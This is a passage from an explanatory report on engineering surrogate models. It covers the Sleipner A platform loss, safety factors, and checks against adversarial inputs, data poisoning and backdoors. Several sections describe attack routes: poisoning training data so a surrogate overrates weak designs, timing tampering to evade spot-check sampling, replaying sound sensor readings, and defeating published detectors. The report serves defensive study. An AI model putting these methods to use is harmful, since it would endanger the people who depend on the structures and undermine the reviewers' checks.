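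*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with aircraft wings. When a search used only the surrogate, the flow simulation returned no valid score for between 63% and 100% of the top-ranked wings, depending on the required lift. An engineer can't accept the surrogate's prediction when the simulation fails, although the failure doesn't prove that the wing is physically impossible.

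Smaller errors are more dangerous during approval because the design still looks normal. *ShapeBench* (2026) reports average drag errors as low as 0.37% in ordinary flow and 2.0% after a stall for a surrogate that predicts the flow around a wing's cross-section. At the best design an optimiser found, the lift-to-drag ratio was off by about 9%, and in some cases by up to 18%. Part of the increase comes from dividing one uncertain number by another.

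These failures are not inevitable. In *CANTO* (2026), a surrogate used to find low-drag shapes stayed within 2.2% of the flow simulation at every optimised design, and all of those designs beat the best comparable ones in the dataset. Affinita and colleagues reduced their median error to 3.5% by keeping the optimiser to designs where the surrogate's estimated uncertainty was low. As Jakeman and colleagues point out, a design model needs to be accurate along the optimiser's path. Neither a low average error on random designs nor an error bar calibrated on them guarantees this, because the optimiser doesn't choose designs at random.

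An attacker could exploit this, perhaps just by corrupting the training data so that the surrogate overrates one kind of weak design, then waiting for the optimiser to find it. The attacker wouldn't need to know which project would use the model or tamper with any of its inputs. These engineering experiments did not test such an attack, but they make it plausible.

### What the safety factor is for

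A safety factor covers ordinary uncertainty, such as a heavier load than expected, slightly weaker steel or a slightly bent column. It also has to make up for known simplifications in the calculation, such as the assumption in Euler's formula that the column is perfectly straight. It is not meant to cover gross mistakes. The basic European standard for structural design, for example, assumes that qualified people do the design and that somebody supervises the work and controls its quality.

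The safety factor still provides a margin, whatever the cause of the error. With a required factor of 2.0, a surrogate has to overstate a column's strength by more than 100% before a column that just passes would fail under its expected load. The fragile surrogate overstates it by about 50%, so on this arithmetic the column would stand despite the attack.

The attack uses up a safety margin meant for other problems. The table shows what happens if the load is 20% higher than expected and the structural column is 15% weaker. The table's right-hand column is for an engineer who trusts the 1,900 kN figure and applies the full load it allows, 950 kN.

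| | 800 kN planned | 950 kN planned |
|---|---|---|
| Factor from the surrogate | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| True factor | 1.59 | 1.34 |
| True factor with a higher load and a weaker column | 1.12 | 0.95 |

The column buckles if its safety factor falls below 1. A column with a true safety factor of 2.0 would still have had 1.42 after the same bad luck. So the attack and the bad luck can bring the column down together, but neither does so alone.

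Structures have less room for error when weight matters. US rules for large aircraft generally use a safety factor of 1.5, because a plane with the safety margins of a bridge would be too heavy to fly. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that floating concrete platforms have the same problem. If the walls are too thick, the structure sinks or becomes unstable under tow, so the designer has to accept a low safety factor and be more careful.

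A safety factor can also be unreliable even when a solver calculates it. Regenwetter, Weaver and Ahmed (2022), in *FRAMED*, simulated 4,118 bicycle frames and found that 3,419 had a safety factor below 1 under at least one load. They had assigned the tube thicknesses at random, so this result doesn't show that most real bicycles are unsafe. But the safety factors also kept changing as they increased the simulation's resolution, probably because it treated the joints between tubes as perfectly sharp corners. A surrogate trained on these results would learn the same doubtful factors, and rerunning the solver at the same resolution would appear to confirm them.

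### The loss of Sleipner A

Independent checks are more likely to miss an error in a real structure than in the column example. A reviewer can use Euler's formula to calculate the column's buckling load of 1,270 kN in a minute, but a real structure has thousands of places to check, and the reviewer has to know where to look.

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Its concrete base was 110 metres high and had 24 large hollow cells. The small triangular shafts between the cells, called tricells, filled with water as the base went down. On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for fitting the deck. The wall of a tricell gave way when the base was about five metres short of the planned depth. Water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes of the first bang. Collins and colleagues put the total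 loss at about $700 million.

The designers used a finite-element analysis with 23,000 elements, with no attacker or learned model involved. It underestimated the shear, the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past another. An investigation by Statoil, the operator, found that the calculated shear at the failed walls was only 53% of the correct value, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). The Norwegian research institute SINTEF likewise says that the analysis, done with the popular program NASTRAN, underestimated the shear stresses by 47%.

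There was also a mistake on the other side of the sum. The rules that the designers used to calculate the wall's strength gave far too high a figure. Collins and colleagues express the strengths as the depth of water whose pressure the wall could resist:

| | Depth of water (m) |
|---|---|
| Wall failed | about 65 |
| Wall should have resisted safely | 70 |
| Strength needed for a factor of 1.5 | 105 |
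| Strength according to the design rules | 120 |

The design had been through an expensive, formal quality-assurance process. The software checked several thousand places on the structure for several hundred load cases, then picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because it had underestimated the load on the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, it did not list the ends of those walls as critical. So the same error that left the wall too weak also kept engineers from checking it by hand. The five premises are therefore not independent, and it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities.

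Statoil's investigators also found that the engineers had relied on the overall analysis with few independent checks of its results. The investigators thought the internal controls of both the builder (Norwegian Contractors) and a subcontractor should have caught the errors.

The loss had more causes than the one bad computer calculation often blamed for it. Statoil also blamed the steel reinforcement in the corners of the tricells and the failure to design the joint separately, and concluded that even correct forces would not have produced a correct design. The figures from Collins and colleagues support this conclusion. If the design rules really gave a strength of 120 metres with the correct shear, the wall would have appeared to have a factor of 1.7 and would still have passed.

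A small improvement in the steel would still have left the wall with too small a safety margin. Collins and Vecchio's analysis suggested that either extending the shear reinforcement higher up the wall or making certain bars about half a metre longer would have added about 20 metres to the head of water the wall could withstand. The wall would then have survived the lowering, but with a safety factor of only about 1.2.

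The explanation of the failure is well supported. Collins and Vecchio's first computer run predicted that the wall would fail at 62 metres, close to the estimated 65. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder's own investigation reached the same main conclusion as the other inquiry, and that a full-scale trial of eight test sections confirmed the causes.

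The design of the replacement is the best evidence that reviewers could have caught the error. The lost gas was worth perhaps $1 million a day, so the engineers didn't wait for corrected software. They designed the replacement by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era, and had built most of it by the time the new computer results arrived. Simple calculations were good enough for one of the most complicated concrete structures of its day, but nobody had applied them in time to the wall that failed.

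The 1991 case shows that a serious error can pass a formal review when the reviewers take their list of weak points from the calculation that contains the error, though one case can't show how often reviews fail today. An attacker who knew how a firm chose its spot checks could try to place an error where the firm wouldn't look. A surrogate trained on the designers' own solver would be little use for verifying that solver's results.

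### Waiting for the load

Most structures never bear the worst load they are designed for, so not every unsafe approval leads to a collapse. The column with a true factor of 1.59 may stand for 80 years, until the building is demolished. If it does, the false approval will have harmed nobody.

But a column's load and strength can change after approval. Suppose corrosion reduces the column's buckling resistance by a fifth, and the owner adds a storey that raises the load from 800 to 1,040 kN. The column can now carry only about 1,016 kN, so it buckles. If its original safety factor had really been 2.0, the factor would still be about 1.23. A proper review of the extension might catch the problem, unless the engineer relied on the approved figure of 1,900 kN. The safety factor after the corrosion and extra load would then appear to be 1.46, which is low but not alarming. A damage monitor might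 detect the corrosion, but it would not show that the column had been too weak from the start.

The base of Sleipner A sits about 20 metres deeper during deck-mating than in operation, so it faced its worst load before the deck, with its accommodation for about 200 people, was in place. An ordinary building isn't tested this way before people use it, and its columns may first carry an exceptional load when the building is full.

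By then it may also be hard to find out what went wrong. Investigators could measure the column and see that it was too weak for its load, but the file would show a passing factor and an almost correct length. If the firm had since retrained its surrogate, the new version might return a sensible 1,280 kN for the same record. Without a copy of the old model, nobody could reproduce the 1,900 kN that got the column approved.

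## Checks that catch or limit wrong results

How useful a check is depends on where the attacker interfered. Rerunning the solver shows that the column surrogate is fragile, but it can't show that a recorded length is false.

The table compares seven common checks. Its entries are judgements based on how each check works and on the experiments described so far.

| Check | Small change that the model mishandles | False input, processed correctly | Poisoned training data | Backdoor |
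|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test on held-out data | No | No | If the damage is widespread | No |
| Range or anomaly filter | If the change stands out | If the value stands out | If the false examples stand out | If the trigger stands out |
| Conservation-law check | Often | No | Often | Often, once triggered |
| Uncertainty estimate or ensemble | Sometimes | No | Rarely, if the models share the data | Rarely, if the models share the flaw |
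| Rerunning the solver | Yes | No | Yes, for the results rerun | Yes, once triggered |
| Independent sensor | If the change exceeds normal scatter | Yes | No | No |
| Signed record | If made after signing | If made after signing | If made after signing | If planted after signing |

### Tests and filters

A held-out accuracy test compares a model's outputs with known answers on examples kept out of training. Vassilev and colleagues report that such tests usually reveal poisoning that makes a model less accurate overall. The tests are poor at detecting an attack that affects only a few inputs. If a poisoned classifier fails on one extra input in 10,000, its accuracy drops by 0.01 percentage points, and a test on 500 random examples has only about a 5% chance of including such an input. The test data may not contain a backdoor's trigger at all.

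The developer also has to test the version that people will use. Developers often quantize a language model, storing its parameters with less precision, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite a model that seemed benign at full precision but was harmful once quantized.

Jakeman and colleagues consider a held-out test insufficient for a scientific model even when there is no attacker, partly because it doesn't show how the error would change with more data or a larger model. They also call for validation against observations not used to train or calibrate the model. For example, researchers could calibrate a glacier model on surface velocities, then check whether it predicts the movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. Separate data also make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to corrupt both the training archive and the later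 measurements.

Range filters reject values outside fixed limits, and anomaly filters reject values or patterns that look unusual. Both work well against crude falsification. Suppose a filter raises an alarm when a normally distributed reading is more than three standard deviations from its average. Unaltered readings set it off 0.27% of the time. If an attacker shifts every reading by one standard deviation, the rate rises only to 2.3%. Tightening the limit to two standard deviations would still catch only 16% of the shifted readings and would reject almost 5% of the unaltered ones.

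More elaborate filters have not solved the problem. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues, who also cite two proofs. One shows that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that resists them. The other shows that reliable detection is impossible when normal and abnormal data overlap. An attacker who replays readings recorded when a bridge was sound exploits this overlap.

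Filtering the training data has similar limits. One early method, designed for spam filters, drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This can remove examples that do general damage, but it can miss false labels for a small group, which may hardly affect overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for defenses against attacks on a whole subpopulation, the kind of attack used in the pneumonia experiment.

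### Equations and error bars

A conservation-law check tests whether a predicted field obeys the physics, for example whether as much water leaves a channel as enters it. But a field can obey the physics perfectly and still be wrong about the real object. Take a rod that runs from x = 0 to x = 1, with both ends kept at a temperature of zero. If f is the heat supplied along the rod and u is the temperature, then in suitable units

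−u″ = f

If f is 2 everywhere, the solution is u = x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.25. If an attacker changes the recorded heat to 3, a perfect surrogate returns 1.5x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.375. This result passes the check because −u″ is exactly 3. The equation contains only the recorded heat, so the check can't detect that the real rod receives a different amount.

The check would expose a fragile surrogate that returned 1.5x(1 − x) for a correct record of f = 2, because the two sides of the equation would differ by 1 everywhere. It also has to include the conditions at the ends of the rod, because the field x(1 − x) + 5x satisfies −u″ = 2 but gives the far end a temperature of 5 instead of zero. The check can't be used on a "sound" label from a damage monitor, because the label has no such equation to satisfy.

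Conservation laws are more useful against false inputs when they connect separate measurements. If one meter shows 0.048 cubic metres of water entering a channel each second and another shows 0.040 leaving, either a meter is wrong or the channel leaks. An attacker would have to falsify both readings consistently to avoid this mismatch.

An uncertainty estimate gives a range around a prediction. Jakeman and colleagues list the sources of uncertainty it should include, such as inexact inputs, limited training data and the randomness of training, and warn that quantifying only one is typically not enough. But the estimate for the inputs normally assumes that nobody has tampered with the instrument. If a tape measures the 4 m column to within 5 mm, the range for the buckling load is about 3 kN either way. If a 5 m column is falsely recorded as 4 m, the prediction is 466 kN too high, far outside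 that range.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions can reveal a fault that only one model has, such as the fragile column surrogate. But if all the models were trained on the same poisoned simulations, they may agree on the wrong value, and their small spread would look like evidence of accuracy.

### When two checks count as one

Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss only 1% if their failures were independent. The failures often aren't independent, because both checks may depend on the same data. Suppose half of all attacks falsify a sensor that both checks rely on, so both miss those attacks. If each check independently misses 10% of the rest, one check alone misses 55% of all attacks, and the two together still miss 50.5%.

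Comparing a surrogate's result with a solver's can reveal an error in either calculation, but not in a recorded length that both use. Similarly, comparing a physics-based forecast with an AI forecast can't reveal that the grid they both started from was falsified. To count the independent checks on a result, an engineer has to trace each one back to the instrument, file or person that supplies its data.

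A second sensor on the same structure helps catch a falsified reading only if the attacker can't easily reach both sensors. If both send their readings through one computer, a single intrusion can alter both. The attacker needs more access if the sensors have separate wiring, storage and maintenance staff. When two sensors disagree, the readings don't show which is wrong, so operators often prefer three. If the readings are 20.0, 20.2 and a false 26.0, the average is 22.1, but the median is 20.2. The median is no longer reliable if the attacker controls two of the three sensors.

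Feeding several kinds of data into one model doesn't have the same effect as comparing them separately. Vassilev and colleagues report that models combining images, text or other types of input are not necessarily harder to fool, even when only one type has been altered. The model may have learned to rely on that type. Researchers have also attacked several types at once.

### What a signature proves

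A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since a particular person or device signed it. The signer's software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If an attacker changes 4.00 m to 4.04 m in a signed record, the hash changes and verification fails.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest keeping records of the origin and integrity of training data, along with ordinary access controls. These records would help protect datasets that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses. If a list included a hash for each file, an attacker who bought one of the domains could not replace its content unnoticed.

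But a signature doesn't show that the content is true. If an accelerometer signs its readings, the operator can detect changes made between the sensor and the model, but the signature is still valid if someone attaches a device that shakes the accelerometer to imitate an undamaged bridge. Someone who invents a table of flood dates can also sign it. A research agent would need a list of organisations whose signatures it should trust, such as the agency that runs the river gauges, and a rule for unsigned data. Rejecting all unsigned data would probably exclude a lot of honest research.

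A downloaded model's signature can show that the file came from the named developer, but not whether the developer put a backdoor in it. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect. If such backdoors prove practical, knowing who had access to the training will matter more.

Records also help after a failure. If the design office had kept a signed copy of the surrogate, the column's record and the output, investigators could still have reproduced the false strength of 1,900 kN years later. Jakeman and colleagues recommend similar record-keeping for honest research, including storing data-processing scripts in a trusted repository.

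### How many results to recompute

An organisation that can't recompute every result may recompute a random sample. If a share q of the outputs is corrupted, and recomputing a corrupted output always exposes it, the chance that n random audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Corrupted outputs | Chance with 100 audits | Chance with 300 audits | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | about 300 |
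| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | about 30,000 |

For the heat exchanger described earlier, 100 solver runs would take 75 to 150 hours on the team's processor, and 30,000 would take between two and a half and five years. Even if 300 audits find no corrupted outputs, the organisation can be only about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its outputs are corrupted. A firm with 50,000 outputs a year could still have nearly 500 corrupted ones.

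The formula also assumes that recomputing exposes the fault. If recomputing exposes only half of the corrupted outputs, 100 audits at a corruption rate of 1% find at least one 39% of the time instead of 63%. If the attacker falsified the inputs and the auditor uses the same inputs, no number of audits will help, and the auditor would have to measure some of the columns.

Random audits are good at catching widespread errors. They worked well in the district B example because 11% of the bridges recorded as sound there were damaged. But an attacker who wants one unsafe column approved needs only one false result, which a random sample will almost certainly miss. Engineers should therefore recompute every result that a safety decision depends on, using independently checked inputs, and use random audits for the rest. For a single column, this means checking its dimensions with a tape measure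 and running the solver once.

Sometimes the decisive case is one that the engineer skipped because of the model's output. In the tower example, the surrogate ranked 400 load cases and the engineer ran the solver on the ten it ranked worst. If one of the other 390 would break the tower, checking 30 of them at random would find it only 8% of the time. Running the solver on all 400 cases may be practical. If it isn't, the engineer could also rank them with a simple hand formula and run the solver on the worst cases from both lists.

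Someone other than the model's supplier should choose the sample of outputs for an auditor to recompute, and only after the model has returned its results. An attacker who knew the sample in advance could avoid tampering with those outputs. The sample also has to include the kind of case an attacker would target, since tampering as selective as fast16's leaves ordinary runs correct.

### Guarantees within a budget

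Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defences against altered inputs that have held up best. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant but doesn't prove that it is safe. The other two can give a certified bound, which is a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter the model's answer.

Before Zhang and Li applied adversarial training to their surrogate of a bending plate, the mean squared error in its predicted displacement was 112 on ordinary inputs and 1,806 on attacked ones, measured against the solver's answer for each altered input. Afterwards, the error stayed between 101 and 127 on all the inputs compared, and accuracy on ordinary inputs improved slightly. But both of their attacks compute the gradient only once, so a stronger attack might have caused larger errors. Yang and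 colleagues' damage monitor, for example, was far less accurate when the attacker could make larger changes than those used in training, or used a better search.

Claims about new defences often fail for this reason. Vassilev and colleagues describe a team that defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each one, and they want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it too. They add that studies of different defences often can't be compared because their assumptions differ.

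The toy damage monitor from the beginning is simple enough to certify by hand. It computes the score 4a − 2b and reports damage when the score is above 1. The damaged bridge scores 1.2, so an attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.2 to hide the damage. An attacker who can move each reading by at most ε can lower the score by at most 6ε, which is not enough if ε is less than about 0.033. The earlier attack used an ε of 0.05, so the certificate would not have covered it.

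Formal verification calculates such limits for neural networks, where the arithmetic is much harder. According to Vassilev and colleagues, its use is restricted by the computing it needs, the size of the networks it can handle and the kinds of calculation it supports.

Randomized smoothing instead runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If there are two labels and the winner has a probability p under normally distributed noise of size σ, no change smaller than

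σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of the change is the square root of its summed squares, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.05 on each reading, the toy monitor labels the bridge damaged about 81% of the time, which gives a limit of about 0.045. The earlier attack had a size of 0.071 on this measure, so it again falls outside the certificate. In practice an engineer has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, which makes the guarantee very likely instead of certain.

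A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, so a wrong label can have one too. For a surrogate, a certificate that the output will barely change can even imply an error. When the column's length changes from 4.00 to 4.04 m, the correct load falls by 25 kN. If a surrogate's output is certified to change by no more than 5 kN, its load must be wrong by at least 10 kN for at least one of the two lengths. A useful certificate would limit the difference between the surrogate's output and the solver's.

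Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, developed a method for bounding the probability that a model that predicts a range of values will fail under attack. The user declares an attack region, the set of changes an attacker might make to each case. A prediction counts as a failure if any change in that region would put the case outside the predicted range. The method calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of failure using only the training data. Users can also calculate these limits for stronger attacks than the model was trained to resist.

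Campi and colleagues prove the result for support vector regression, an established method of fitting such ranges, and then extend it to a broader family of methods. The proof assumes that the training examples are independent samples from the same population as later cases, so poisoned training data could invalidate the result. The result also limits only how often the model fails across many cases. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for ranking designs, but it gives little assurance to an engineer who has to approve one column.

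Another kind of guarantee limits how much harm poisoned data can do. A developer can split the training data into 11 parts, train one model on each and take a vote among their answers. If an attacker has corrupted examples in at most five parts, at least six models are trained on clean data, and their answer wins the vote whenever they agree. The drawback is that each model learns from only an eleventh of the data.

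### What the rules require

The NIST guidance by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary. It says that current defences reduce accuracy or need more computing, and that organisations may have to choose between accuracy, robustness and fairness. It deliberately doesn't specify how much risk an organisation should accept, so an engineer can't use it as a pass/fail standard. The 16 recommendations by Jakeman and colleagues are also proposals for good practice. They cover problem definition, verification, validation and documentation, but none of their headings mentions an attacker.

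The European Union's AI Act has robustness and cybersecurity provisions for general-purpose AI models (Article 55) and for AI systems it classifies as high-risk (Article 15). The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of the high-risk rules, which require providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. Systems that keep learning after release need safeguards against biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. The false bridge records affected the department's next model through this kind of feedback.

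Article 15 sets no numerical limits, and its wording leaves gaps. The cybersecurity duty concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It is less clear how it applies to an employee with legitimate access, or to a contractor who submits a false column length to a model that works correctly. A separate duty to be resilient to errors and inconsistencies might cover some of these cases. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The paper is meant to inform the technical standards that will specify what the high-risk rules require.

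Those standards are late, which is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives for amending the Act in July 2026. The high-risk duties now apply later:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products under EU safety law, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

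Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both dates. The first was postponed from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, so Article 15 does not yet apply to these systems in October 2026.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps to decide whether a system is high-risk. A system counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for automation or for optimising performance doesn't qualify. A monitor sold to warn of a bridge collapse seems to qualify, while a surrogate sold to speed up design may not, even if an engineer later relies on it for a safety decision. A system that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. How much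 this protects against adversarial examples will depend on what the assessors test.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, notes that harmonised AI standards under the machinery rules are not yet available. Until they are, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

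It is hard to establish which aviation, nuclear or building regulators already test learned models for deliberate manipulation, because they could do so under their general verification rules without publishing a separate procedure. Such a test would mean little unless the regulator stated what access the attacker has, how much the attacker may change an input, and how the regulator obtains the correct answer for each altered input.
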